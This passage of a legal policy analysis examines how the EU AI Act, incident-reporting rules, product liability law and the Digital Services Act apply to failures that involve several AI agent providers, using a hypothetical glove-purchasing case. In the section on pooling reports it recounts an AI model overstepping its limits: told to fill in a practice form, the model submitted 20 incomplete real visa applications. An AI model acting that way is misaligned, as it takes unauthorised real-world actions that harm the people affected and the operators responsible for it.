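Gardhouse and colleagues trace such gaps to the Act's design, which they call artefact-centric. The Act's duties apply to a particular model or system, on the assumption that somebody can identify the risks of that artefact, attribute them to a company and reduce them. An agent's risks also depend on where it operates, which tools it can use and what its owner allows it to do. In the purchasing case, the only change between the previous evening and 8.05 was to a figure in D's database, while A's model stayed the same.

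Gardhouse and colleagues compare the Act with newer laws in California and New York, whose stricter duties depend on the developer's characteristics. This approach avoids some arguments about how to classify a model, but it limits the law to large companies. It would cover A and perhaps C but, like the AI Act, would miss B and D. They would rather have regulators focus on the permissions and interfaces that shape what agents do, and on existing fields of law such as contract, tort and financial regulation.

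The Act can be defended for attaching duties to models and systems, because this makes clear what each company has to do. An ecosystem cannot install a filter, answer a regulator or pay a fine, and if a law made everyone responsible for the whole, each company might wait for the others to act. The more serious omission is that no company has to report which other companies' models and tools its agents depend on. Legislators could add that duty and keep the rest of the design.

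Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that the Act applies to agents in principle, so the problem is less its scope than how well its rules fit them. They focus mainly on high-risk agents that run on a top-tier model, which are subject to the most duties. For ordinary commercial agents like those in the purchasing case, scope is also a problem.

### Could the scientific panel warn about several models at once?

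The panel may be able to raise a wider range of dangers than A has to assess, because an alert about a concrete risk at EU level, the first ground, need not concern high-impact capabilities. The panel could therefore warn that agents running on A's model all react the same way to a false stock figure, even if A had concluded that this was not a systemic risk.

It is less certain that the scientific panel could put A's and C's models into a single alert. Article 90 refers to "a general-purpose AI model" and requires the alert to name the contact point of "the provider". It does not forbid an alert that names two models and two contact points. But the Office could reply that such an alert does not meet the formal requirements, and its two weeks to decide begin only once an alert is complete.

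Parallel alerts would be safer, one about A's model and another about C's, each with the same description of the pattern attached. The panel would need a majority for each alert and would have to explain why that particular model poses a risk. This is easier for A's model, on which 300 agents made the same move, than for C's, whose agents raised a price in response to what looked like a shortage. With ten models involved, the panel would need ten votes and ten sets of reasons for one problem.

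The wording of Article 90 creates a small problem for the alert about C. The first ground for an alert covers any general-purpose model, but the list of required contents includes the contact point of the provider of a model "with systemic risk", and C's model is not in that tier. The sensible interpretation is that the panel should name whichever provider is concerned, because otherwise the first ground would lose much of its effect.

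An alert could not be about B's agent or D's tool. If the panel thought that D was the real weakness, it could say so in the alert's description of the facts. It could also issue an ordinary opinion about shared tools without having to accuse any provider, but an opinion would not start the two-week period.

### What the AI Office could lawfully do next

After two parallel alerts, the Office could send requests for information to both A and C. It could ask A how many customers use its model for purchasing, whether their agents share data sources, and how A had assessed the risk of simultaneous reactions. It could ask C only questions that would help it check C's lighter duties or whose answers the panel needed for its work. If C's model is available for download, C may not know who uses it to sell gloves.

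The Office could then evaluate A's model, and Article 92 does not require it to test the model alone. It could run 300 copies of a buying agent on A's model, connect them to an imitation of D's tool, feed them a false zero and measure how closely their errors agree. This would give an estimate of the correlation, which tests of a single agent cannot reveal. For the other side of the market, the Office would need no legal power to use C's model, because anyone can download it. This kind of experiment is the closest the Office could come to testing the ecosystem under the present law.

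A might object that the experiment tests D's mistake and C's model as much as A's own model. The Office would have a good answer as long as it drew conclusions only about A's model, for example that the model cancels orders because of one implausible figure. Its argument would be weaker if it tried to hold A responsible for the price that B's agent had charged.

The dispute about the definition would return if the Commission wanted to order A to reduce the risk, because it would need serious and substantiated concern about a *systemic* risk. A could again argue that simpler software would have failed in the same way. Binding commitments would be a practical way to avoid the dispute. A might agree to make its model check a second source before it cancels an order because of a sudden zero, and the Commission could then close the case without deciding what "specific" means.

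For C, the Commission could insist on the basic duties or consider designating the model. It could in theory restrict the model's availability, but that would be hard to justify for an ordinary price rise and ineffective once people had copies. For B, the Office could only pass its findings to national authorities. It could write to D asking for help, but D could refuse.

### Each link in the purchasing case

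| Link | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Company A's model by itself | Covered | A has the full duties for models with systemic risk |
| Hundreds of agents on A's model making the same mistake | Arguable | It depends on whether the risk is "specific to" high-impact capabilities |
| Company C's documents and copyright policy | Covered | The basic duties apply, with exemptions for open-source models |
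| Systemic risks from C's model | Not covered | The model is below the top tier, unless the Commission designates it |
| Start-up B's changes to C's model | Not covered | B's training is far below a third of the original, and connecting tools does not count |
| B's selling agent, and the retailers' and wholesalers' use of agents | Not covered, apart from staff knowledge and transparency | The agents are not high-risk |
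| Company D's tool | Not covered | It is not an AI system |
| Contracts between D and the companies whose agents call its tool | Not covered | Article 25(4) applies only to high-risk systems |
| Separate alerts about A's and C's models | Covered | Each alert concerns one model and one provider |
| A single alert about both models | Arguable | Article 90 refers to one model and one provider, but does not forbid more |
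| The loop between buying agents, selling agents and D's tool | Not covered | No company or authority has a duty to examine it, though the AI Office could simulate it while evaluating A's model |

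## Who reports and who answers when a failure spans several providers?

Nobody has to report the purchasing failure as a whole. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems and providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents, and here only company A belongs to either group. A might never hear about the hospital, or might believe in good faith that company D's false stock figure was to blame. Investigators could probably reconstruct the morning's events from everybody's records, but no authority can demand them all. A company can owe compensation even if it had nothing to report.

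### Two duties to report

Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four harms:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

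The definition mentions only AI systems. Article 55(1)(c) of the EU AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to track, document and report serious incidents "without undue delay", and Commitment 9 of the Code of Practice adds the details. The table compares this duty with the one in Article 73.

| | High-risk AI systems (Article 73) | Models with systemic risk (Article 55 and Commitment 9) |
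|---|---|---|
| Who reports | The system's provider | The model's provider |
| Recipient | The market surveillance authority where the incident occurred, or the AI Office for systems it supervises | The AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities |
| Causal link | The system led to the harm, or probably did | The model's involvement led to the harm, or probably did |
| Disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
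| Serious cybersecurity breach | No separate deadline | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Other serious harm | 15 days | 15 days |
| Follow-up | A complete report if the initial one was incomplete | Updates every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolution |

These are the latest permitted dates, counted from when the provider becomes aware of the incident or, under the Code, of its model's involvement. The deadlines for models come from the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), in its chapter on safety and security, so a company that has not signed the Code only has to report without "undue delay".

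According to the Future of Life Institute's (2025) summary, a signatory's report must cover the timeline, the harm, the people affected, the chain of events, the model's involvement, corrective actions and the root cause. The Commission has published a template for these reports. Filing one is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

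### Article 73 applies, but to almost nothing yet

Article 73 formally took effect on 2 August 2026. But the European Union's Digital Omnibus postponed the part of the Act that classifies systems as high-risk. On the most natural reading, no system is legally high-risk before December 2027, so until then no provider has anything to report under Article 73.

Many systems will stay exempt for longer. Under the amended Article 111(2), the rules cover a high-risk system already on the market only if its design later changes significantly. A company could launch a system in November 2027 and keep selling it unchanged without reporting incidents. The exception is systems meant for public authorities, which come under the rules by August 2030. Agent developers may not stay exempt for long, because they often replace the underlying model, which could well count as a significant change.

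The Omnibus also created a different route for high-risk systems under the AI Office's supervision. Their providers report to the Office, which passes the information to the authority in the country where the provider or its legal representative is based. If a company with a representative in Ireland sells an agent that injures someone in Finland, the Irish authority receives the report, but the new paragraph does not require the Office to tell the Finnish authority.

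### What counts as a cause

The Act required the Commission to issue guidance on Article 73 by 2 August 2025. The Commission published a draft on 26 September and took comments until 7 November (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). The law firm Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from August 2026, but the Commission appears not to have published one by early December.

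The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) adopts a but-for test, under which an incident is a cause if the harm, in its concrete form, would not, or probably would not, have occurred without it. Indirect causes count too, so if an AI system misreads a scan and a doctor relies on that reading to choose the wrong treatment, the system's provider must report the harm. The draft excludes harm that results from unexpected use or unexpected errors by the system's users.

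Each of the draft's examples of indirect harm involves one AI system and the people who rely on it. The draft does not discuss failures that involve several providers' systems, and the but-for test gives odd results for them. In the purchasing case, 300 agents each tried to buy 60 boxes of gloves from a wholesaler that had 6,000. If any one agent had stayed out, the others would still have ordered 17,940 boxes and the hospital would still have gone without. Boxes would have been left only if more than 200 agents had stayed out. Each retailer can therefore correctly say that its own agent made no difference, although together the agents bought all the stock.

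The test works better when applied to what the agents shared. Without A's model, or without D's false zero, the wave of orders would probably not have happened. A regulator who tests each agent separately therefore finds no cause, but would find at least two by testing the shared model and tool.

The Act sets a special two-day deadline for a "widespread infringement", a term that covers only conduct that breaks EU law. The broadest form of the definition also requires the same operator to be responsible in at least three member states. Hundreds of retailers that each make one lawful purchase therefore do not meet the definition, even if the resulting failure spans several countries.

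### Who would report the purchasing failure

Late gloves are not a serious incident in themselves. A two-day delay is reversible, so it does not meet the test for critical infrastructure. However, the draft treats a longer stay in hospital as serious harm to health. Suppose that the hospital postpones an operation for lack of gloves and a patient has to stay an extra week. Company A might then have to report to the AI Office within 15 days. None of the others has a duty to report, and each could honestly believe that the cause lay elsewhere:

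- **Start-up B** could say that its agent sold available stock to willing buyers.
- **Company C** may not know that B uses its model at all.
- **Company D** could say that it corrected the figure within half an hour.
- **Each retailer** could say that its order was too small to matter.

A's own deadline might never start. The hospital knows that its wholesaler ran out of gloves, but it cannot find out which model the other buyers used. Signatories must monitor media reports, research and incident databases, and let downstream developers, users and others report incidents to them. These measures would not help if everyone involved thought the shortage was ordinary.

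If A does find out, it can say in good faith that its model acted sensibly on false information from someone else's tool. Under a but-for test this is no excuse, because the model can be a cause of the harm even if the tool is one too. But the draft guidance expressly excludes Article 55, so A could argue for a narrower test under which its model did not "lead to" the harm. A would be sensible to report anyway and name the tool, so that the Office could ask whether other agents depend on it.

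Gardhouse and colleagues argue that disclosure duties do not adequately address responsibility that is split among several providers. A duty to report works well when one company can see that its product caused harm. When a failure spans several providers, the company that must report sees too little to tell whether its product was the cause, and the companies that see more are not required to report.

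Even incidents at a single company have raised doubts about what it must report. The Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report about the RubyGems security incident, although the AI Office knew of it and was in contact with the company. Euractiv notes in *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* that the Act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to require a report. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) consider July's break-in at Hugging Face reportable but warn that future incidents may not be. Fischer and Presta (2026) observe in *AI Goes Off Script* that, in practice, companies still decide how, when and what to report.

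### Three reports that never meet

More reports will not necessarily solve the problem. Suppose the same morning happens in 2028, when the high-risk rules apply in full. A hospital's new triage agent, built by a software firm, reads the false zero from D's tool and sends an emergency patient elsewhere, and the patient gets worse on the way. In another country, a hospital that uses no AI postpones operations because its gloves have not arrived.

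1. **Company A reports to the AI Office.** It describes a sudden wave of cancellations after an outside tool returned a wrong figure.
2. **The software firm reports to the market surveillance authority in the first country.** It describes a triage agent that received wrong data about supplies.
3. **The second hospital reports to the authority responsible for critical services in its own country.** It describes a late delivery. The EU's directive on critical entities requires such a notice within 24 hours if the disruption is significant and the country has designated the hospital as critical.

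All three reports can be honest and, as far as their authors know, complete, even though only D connects them and the second hospital has never heard of D.

The Commission should receive two of these reports, because Article 73(11) requires national authorities to notify it immediately of every serious incident. Someone there would still have to notice that a report about buying gloves and one about an emergency patient had the same origin. The draft guidance barely covers this step. Its section on the Commission's role is one unfinished line about informing other authorities and an "Alert System".

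Exceptions for providers that must report under other laws scatter the reports further. If the triage agent is also a medical device, its provider reports only breaches of fundamental rights under Article 73 and reports harm to health under medical device rules. Banks and electricity companies have their own reporting systems. These exceptions spare companies from reporting the same event twice, but they make it less likely that one official sees all the reports.

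### Finding the cause

Investigators start with logs, which are time-stamped records of what each agent received, did and sent. Here, the logs would show D's tool returning a zero at 8.00 and the agents cancelling orders five minutes later. This sequence suggests that the zero caused the cancellations but does not prove it, since the agents might have cancelled for another reason.

Replay is a stronger test. Investigators rebuild the situation from the logs, run the agents again and then change one component at a time. They have to repeat each run, because an agent can act differently on the same input. Suppose that the hospital goes without gloves in 92 of 100 replays. With D's figure corrected and everything else unchanged, that happens in only 3. With the zero restored but A's model set to check a second source before cancelling, it happens in 6. With B's agent set to reserve some stock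 for hospitals, it happens in 4. (All these numbers are invented.)

Any of the three changes would have prevented the failure, so the experiment does not identify a single cause. It does show which remedies work, so a regulator could choose the cheapest or most reliable, which here is probably for D to mark missing figures. Investigators also need to test changing several components at once, because removing one retailer's agent has no effect but removing 250 does.

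Replay requires the exact version of each model, its settings and instructions, and a copy of the data the tools returned. A provider may have replaced the model before an investigation starts. Article 73 partly deals with this by requiring the provider of a high-risk system to tell the authorities before altering it in a way that could affect the investigation. Under the draft guidance, alterations include software updates and changes to log files. The rule does not apply to D, which could overwrite the false zero and keep no record of it.

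### Can software identify the agent at fault?

Reading thousands of log entries by hand is slow, so researchers are trying to automate it. Zhang and colleagues began this work in 2025 with *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* They collected failed runs from multi-agent systems and asked experts to mark which agent was responsible and at which step it made the decisive mistake. Their dataset, Who&When, contains 184 failure logs, 126 from automatically generated systems and 58 from a hand-built one, according to *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026).

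Zhang and colleagues tried three ways of using a language model to find the agent and step responsible for a failure: showing it the whole log at once, going through the log step by step, and repeatedly halving the section to search. The best method for finding the agent was right in 53.5 per cent of cases, and the best method for finding the step was right in 14.2 per cent. Most of the systems had few agents, so guessing the agent would also do fairly well. *POIROT* (2026) reuses 121 of the cases, of which 23 have two agents, 89 have three and 9 have four. In those cases, picking an agent at random would be right about 36 per cent of the time.

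Later in 2025, West, Weng and colleagues asked a model to work out what would have happened if an agent had acted differently (*Abduct, Act, Predict*). This raised accuracy in identifying the exact step at fault to about 47 per cent for the automatically generated systems and 29 per cent for the hand-built one. That is a large improvement, but an investigator relying on the method would still pick the wrong step more often than the right one.

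Research in 2026 has focused on better evidence and on how agents depend on one another's output. Experts reading a log afterwards can disagree about what went wrong. Who&When Pro, a larger collection described in *ReCast* (2026), avoids this by starting with successful runs. Its creators insert one error into each and keep the run only if it then fails, so they know what caused the failure. The collection contains 12,326 failed runs, covering 15 agent frameworks and 18 types of error.

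Newer methods also trace the path an error took. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* turns the log into a map of causes. *BLADE* (2026) examines how agents used the information they had, and its tests remove any data that would reveal where the researchers had inserted the error. *DeFA* (2026) follows dependencies between steps and gives separate scores for answers within one or three steps of the right one. These scores are useful because a method that finds the right part of a long log saves most of the work, even if it misses the exact entry.

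These tests insert one error, so the failure has one known origin, but in the purchasing case three companies could each have prevented the harm. Some researchers have begun to allow for this. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) introduces 289 cases in which experts can give more than one valid explanation, and *POIROT* frames the task as finding the component *or components* that caused a fault.

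The other difference is access to records. In *BLADE*'s tests, for example, every method receives the complete record of the run. An investigator of the purchasing failure would have to assemble that record from hundreds of companies, and even better software could not find a false zero in a log that the investigator had not received.

### The records an investigator needs

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) divides the causes of incidents into three groups. System factors include a model's training data, contextual factors include malicious instructions hidden in a web page, and cognitive factors include an agent's misunderstanding of a request. To tell them apart, investigators need activity logs, access to the system and its documentation, and information about the tools it used. Much of this is too sensitive to publish, so databases built from news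 reports lack it.

| Record | Who has it in the purchasing case | Who could demand it under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs: instructions, reasoning, calls to tools and the replies | The retailers, the wholesalers, B and perhaps A | National authorities, if they investigate the agents; the AI Office, for A's own records |
| Model documentation, the exact version and access for replay | A and C | The AI Office, with much wider powers over A |
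| The tool's data history, outages and corrections | D | Nobody |

Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers and deployers keep such information and give it to investigators on request. The Act requires neither for ordinary commercial agents, so the retailers could delete their logs the same evening.

### Identifiers and shared logs

An agent identifier is a label that an agent attaches to its requests. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) discusses identifiers together with activity logs and real-time monitoring. If every buying agent's label had named its model, D could have told an investigator that the 300 agents used the same model. A digital signature would make such labels hard to forge, but agents could still omit them unless the service rejected unlabelled agents.

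A permanent label seriously weakens privacy. If an agent shops, reads the news and books doctors' appointments for one person, websites could use its label to connect these activities. A supplier could also recognise a competitor's agent and learn that company's buying habits. An issuer could instead give the agent a different label for each service and keep the key that connects them, releasing it only to an authority with a legal right to ask for it. The issuer would then hold very sensitive information, so somebody would have to supervise the issuer too.

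Shared logs would connect the actions themselves. Engineers already do this within a single company by attaching a reference number to a request and passing that number from one program to the next. If agents did the same across companies, an investigator could trace D's zero to a cancellation and then to a new order. Each company could keep its own log and share only the reference numbers until an authority asked for more.

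Logs contain more trade secrets than labels do. A buying agent's instructions may state the highest price it can pay, which would be useful to a competitor. Sharing prices could also help sellers' agents collude, as simulations by Keppo and colleagues suggest. A company under suspicion also controls its own log and might alter it. As a simple safeguard, the company could deposit a cryptographic fingerprint of the log with a third party every day. The fingerprint reveals nothing useful about the log's contents, but it will no longer match if someone later changes an entry.

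Identifiers seem worth requiring first for agents that can spend money or control important services. Logging all agent activity would cost much more and collect large amounts of personal data about harmless tasks.

### Pooling reports in the AI Office

Hoefer (2026) argues in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that AI harms would be easier to deal with if everybody worked from the same factual record. He describes an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice page failed to load, the model found the real form and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications over several months. Anthropic itself reported this to the government. Such a report is useful to other companies because a broken test page could mislead their agents too.

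The EU has an advantage in incident reporting. In July 2025, only China and the EU had made it mandatory for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). In the United States, the White House's AI task force demanded immediate disclosure in October 2026 and had an official begin designing a process for it.

The Commission will receive most reports under the AI Act, either directly or through national authorities. It could make them comparable by adding standard fields for the time, the model version, and the tools and other companies' agents involved. With 500 reports a year, staff would have 124,750 possible pairs, far too many to compare by hand, but a computer could find in seconds every pair involving the same tool.

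A pool of detailed reports would attract spies and hackers, since it would list weaknesses that companies had not yet fixed. Companies might also write less candidly if they expected the Office to fine them for what they disclosed. The Office could limit access, remove names before sharing reports with national authorities, and publish only general patterns. Pooling still would not have caught the purchasing failure unless A had reported it. A voluntary reporting channel for hospitals, tool suppliers and start-ups would bring in some of the missing reports without placing new duties on every small firm.

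Under EU Regulation 996/2010, an independent authority in each country investigates air accidents solely to prevent future ones, not to assign blame, and has access to the flight recorders and the wreckage. Investigators from the countries where the aircraft was designed, built and operated can take part, so one inquiry covers all the companies involved. Cybersecurity has a looser arrangement, in which the Commission or a network of national crisis authorities can ask the EU's cybersecurity agency to review a major incident if the member states concerned approve. An inquiry into AI agents would be more like an air accident inquiry because it would have to combine several companies' records. However, investigators would have no equivalent of flight recorder data unless someone had already required the agents to keep a comparable record.

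### Who pays

The replay experiment identified three changes that would have prevented the shortage, but it did not establish whether A, B or D was legally responsible to the patient. To decide that, a court also has to ask what the law required of each company and whether the law compensates this kind of harm.

The revised Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and makes manufacturers liable for defects even if they were not careless. If several companies are liable for the same harm, an injured person can claim the full amount from any one of them, and that company can then seek contributions from the others. This helps a patient who cannot tell which of four companies made the decisive mistake. Courts can also order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume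 a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be right.

D might be liable under this directive even though the AI Act leaves D out. The directive covers digital services that a product needs in order to work, such as live traffic data for a navigation device, and a stock feed for a buying agent looks similar. D could argue that the retailers connected the feed themselves and that the agent's manufacturer had no control over it.

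The patient would still face a difficult case, because they would have to persuade a court that an agent for buying shop supplies was defective for not protecting a hospital patient its maker had never considered. The hospital could not use the directive, since only individuals can claim, and only for harms such as injury and damage to private property.

The AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in 2022 and withdrew in 2025, would have helped with claims based on fault. Courts could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that a company's fault had influenced what its AI system did. The claimant would still have had to prove that the system's output caused the damage, which is hardest when orders pass through hundreds of agents. Since the agents in the purchasing case are not high-risk, the disclosure rule would not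 have covered them. The hospital therefore has to rely on its contract with the wholesaler or on national law, and without D's records it may never be able to trace the shortage to the zero that started it.

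## What does the Digital Services Act offer as a template?

Under the Digital Services Act (DSA), very large online platforms and search engines must look for systemic risks in their own services, pay for independent audits and give researchers access to their data. These rules could work well for a large AI agent marketplace run by one company. They would help much less in the purchasing case, where no company sees or controls the whole. The Commission was slow to enforce the risk duties, but since May 2026 it has fined two companies for breaching them.

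### The duties step by step

Slaughter and May counts 28 services in the strictest tier of the DSA after the latest designations in August 2026. Their main duties and the Commission's powers over them are as follows.

1. **Designation (Article 33).** A service qualifies when it has at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, or about a tenth of the population, as Peers (2026) explains. The provider counts its own users. The extra duties start four months after the Commission notifies it of the designation.
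2. **Risk assessment (Article 34).** At least once a year, the provider must assess four groups of risks: illegal content; harm to fundamental rights; harm to civic discourse, elections and public security; and harm to public health, minors and people's well-being, including gender-based violence. It must also do so before launching any feature that is likely to have a critical impact on these risks.
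3. **Mitigation (Article 35).** The provider must take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks it finds, such as redesigning a feature or changing how it recommends content.
4. **Crisis response (Article 36).** If extraordinary circumstances seriously threaten public security or public health, the Commission can order providers to check whether their services contribute to the threat, and to act if they do. A board of national regulators must first recommend this. The provider chooses the measures.
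5. **Independent audit (Article 37).** Every year, an outside auditor gives an opinion on the provider's compliance, which can be positive, positive with comments, or negative. The provider pays. Unless the opinion is positive, it has a month to report how it will carry out the auditor's recommendations or why it will not.
6. **Data access (Article 40).** Regulators can demand data to check compliance. Researchers who pass a vetting procedure can request internal data to study systemic risks, and other researchers can use data that is publicly accessible on the service.
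7. **Supervisory fee (Article 43).** Providers pay for the Commission's supervision, up to 0.05 per cent of their worldwide annual net income. A company with a profit of €4 billion would pay at most €2 million.
8. **Fines.** The Commission can fine a provider up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover. It has exclusive competence over the systemic-risk duties, according to Loyens & Loeff's *The Commission takes the lead*. Users who suffer losses because of a breach can also seek compensation, as the European Parliamentary Research Service (2024) notes.

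*Charting systemic risk management as a regulatory paradigm in EU digital legislation* treats the DSA and the AI Act as two examples of one regulatory approach, distinct from other risk-based EU laws. Under both, the company first assesses its risks and the regulator then checks the assessment. Karathanasis, in *The Regulatory Interplay Between the AI Act and the DSA*, contrasts the AI Act's focus on what a model can do with the DSA's focus on platform-level risks.

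The difference would matter in the purchasing case, where company A could argue under the AI Act that the risk was not specific to advanced models. A provider could not argue this under the DSA, because Article 34 covers risks from the design, functioning or use of a service, however simple its technology.

### What the first assessments and audits contained

Companies such as TikTok, Amazon and Meta published their first risk assessments and audits in late 2024, and regulators spent the following year searching these documents for the most prominent and recurrent risks (Scott, 2025, *Assessing What an EU Report Says About Systemic Risks*). The public had to wait about 19 months after the first designations to see them, because a provider need not publish its assessment until three months after it receives the audit report.

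The assessments cover the four groups of risks and describe the provider's safeguards. The audits give a conclusion on each duty. In March 2025, a network of civil society organisations complained that the first assessments focused on what users post, contained too little about the design of the services, and gave few figures to show whether the safeguards worked.

The Commission found similar faults in the 2024 assessment by Temu, a Chinese online marketplace. Temu relied on general information about online shopping instead of evidence about its own service, according to the European Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026). It also failed to examine properly how its recommendations and influencers might spread illegal products, as The Brussels Times' *EU hits Temu with largest-ever fine under Digital Services Act* reports. A regulator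 can learn almost nothing from an assessment that any online shop could have submitted, even if it is long.

An audit should catch a flawed risk assessment, but Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) points out in *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part* that companies select their own auditors. Companies choose their financial auditors too, but accountants have had generations to agree on what correct accounts look like, and there is no such agreement on how to assess a risk to elections. It is much easier for an auditor to confirm that a company held the meetings, followed its method and kept the documents than to confirm that it reached the right answer.

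The regulators' board must also publish a yearly overview of the most prominent and recurrent risks across all the designated services. *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (Watolla, 2026) critically examines the first overview. The overview is the only regular document under the DSA that covers the services together, but if it draws mainly on the companies' own reports, it will omit any risk that all of them overlooked.

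### Three fines and what they were for

By early December 2026, the European Commission had imposed three fines under the DSA. The dates and amounts in the table come from its enforcement record.

| Company | Proceedings opened | Fine | Duties concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | December 2023 | €120 million, December 2025 | Deceptive design of its verification badge (Article 25), advertising repository (Article 39) and researchers' access to public data (Article 40(12)) |
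| Temu | October 2024 | €200 million, May 2026 | Risk assessment (Article 34) |
| AliExpress | March 2024 | €550 million, July 2026 | Risk assessment and mitigation (Articles 34 and 35) |

The fine on X did not concern the duties to assess and mitigate risk in Articles 34 and 35, so for almost three years after the first services came under the DSA, it was unclear whether the Commission would penalise a bad risk assessment. *Waiting for the DSA's Big Enforcement Moment*, written before any sanctions, attributes the slow pace of enforcement to the complexity of the law and to political pressures, including trade negotiations with the United States. The Commission has since imposed two fines for breaching the risk duties, totalling €750 million, or 86 per cent of all fines under the DSA.

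Both fines concern illegal goods, which are probably the easiest systemic risk to prove. A regulator can buy a toy and have a laboratory test it. Showing that a recommendation system has damaged civic discourse is far harder, and the Commission has not yet fined anyone for that. This is fairly encouraging for the supervision of AI agents, because regulators can also count cancelled orders and mistaken payments.

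A case can continue after a fine. In October 2026, the Commission accepted Temu's plan to assess its own risks more specifically and measure the results with "reliable metrics" (The Brussels Times, 2026, *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law*). Three weeks later, it preliminarily found that Temu's mitigation measures were also inadequate, citing ineffective product checks, weak content moderation and an ineffective system of sanctions (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds Temu in breach of the Digital Services Act*). AliExpress called its own fine disproportionate and said it was considering all available options (Corder, 2026, *EU hits AliExpress with a record 550 million-euro fine*).

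The three cases took 19 to 28 months from the opening of proceedings to the fine. The Commission can get results much faster when a company has just launched something new. In April 2024, it opened proceedings over TikTok Lite, an app that rewarded people for watching videos, because TikTok had launched the rewards in the EU without first assessing their risks. It also said it intended to impose interim measures. TikTok suspended the rewards two days later, and in August it made a binding commitment to withdraw them.

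For agents, the duty to assess a new feature before launch may therefore be more useful than the yearly assessment. An agent platform that planned to let its agents make payments without asking the user would have to examine the risks first. In January 2026, the Commission opened an investigation into X's recommendation systems and its chatbot, Grok. The case will test the DSA's rules on AI inside a platform.

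### ChatGPT as a search engine

On 31 August 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. It is the first AI chatbot in the DSA's top tier (Stanciuc, 2026, *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*). OpenAI had reported an average of 159.1 million monthly users in the EU for the six months to March 2026, more than three times the threshold. Microsoft's Bing, which has been in the top tier since 2023, has 119 million.

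ChatGPT's search function had 120.4 million users in October 2025, according to Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026). *Searching for Answers* argues that a service can be a search engine even if it writes an answer instead of listing links. Mast (2026), in *Neue EU-Regulierung für ChatGPT wirft Fragen auf*, considers the classification defensible but expects its effects to depend on how the Commission applies it.

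OpenAI must comply with the additional duties by January 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. It will have to assess and mitigate the risks of its service, undergo audits and publish a repository of the advertisements it runs. Researchers will be able to request data, for example to study how ChatGPT chooses its sources. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) reports that AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy organisation, is already using this right to investigate whether Google's AI summaries take readers away from news sites.

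It is unclear how much of ChatGPT these duties cover, because the Commission has not published the decision. According to The Next Web's *The EU has regulated ChatGPT as a search engine*, which draws on Politico's reporting, a question about who is standing in a local election should fall under the DSA, but a conversation about whom to vote for may not. Christel Schaldemose, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the DSA, objects that emotional dependence and manipulative design are risks of the chatbot itself and fall outside the strictest duties.

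Article 34 covers a service's "related systems", and Vermeulen and Lemoine see a case for including the chat function, which would get around the problem. By the same reasoning, an agent that searches the web through ChatGPT and then books a hotel might also count. The argument is weaker for an agent that never searches, such as one that only sorts a company's invoices.

The timetable is also slow for a product that changes quickly. In October 2025, OpenAI disclosed a user figure well above the threshold, and its first additional duties apply 15 months later. If the first audit takes the full year the rules allow, the public may not see OpenAI's first risk assessment until spring 2028.

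### One matrix for two enforcement teams

OpenAI will soon have to assess systemic risks both from its models under the AI Act and from its search engine under the DSA. The two laws' lists of systemic risks overlap on some subjects, such as manipulation, and leave others out. Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now told Politico that the AI Act guidance focuses more on "so-called existential risks than risks to fundamental rights". A teenager's emotional dependence on a chatbot could therefore fall outside both laws.

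Lena-Maria Böswald examines this problem for interface, a European think tank, in *Different risks, different rules? The case of ChatGPT under the DSA and the AI Act*. She proposes a shared risk matrix for the two enforcement teams. A simple version might look like this for ChatGPT:

| Risk | DSA team | AI Office |
|---|---|---|
| False information about an election in search results | Leads | Advises on how the model produces errors |
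| Help with a cyberattack | Checks effects on public security | Leads |
| Emotional dependence in long conversations | Unclear | Covered only if it amounts to a systemic risk of the model |
| Agents from several companies misleading one another | Probably not covered | Arguable |

The entries are illustrative, but filling in the table would probably be useful because officials would have to write down who is responsible for each risk and would easily notice an empty row. OpenAI could also test for a risk once and use the results in both assessments.

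Both teams belong to the same department of the Commission, so drawing up a matrix should not be difficult. Sharing the evidence behind it could be difficult, because the company would have to consent. A matrix also cannot create a power that neither team has, so if the last row stayed empty, legislators would have to create that power.

### Testing the regime on a marketplace for agents

Suppose company E runs an online marketplace where agents buy and sell for 60 million people and businesses in the EU. The agents all have to use E's software, and E records every order. If the purchasing failure happened there, E would see all the cancellations and new orders.

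**The threshold** works reasonably well for E. The Commission has designated the App Store and Google Play, so a public store where developers offer agents might fall under the DSA without a change in the law. A company whose agents carry out private tasks for their users fits the definitions less well, because it may neither publish other people's content nor run a search engine.

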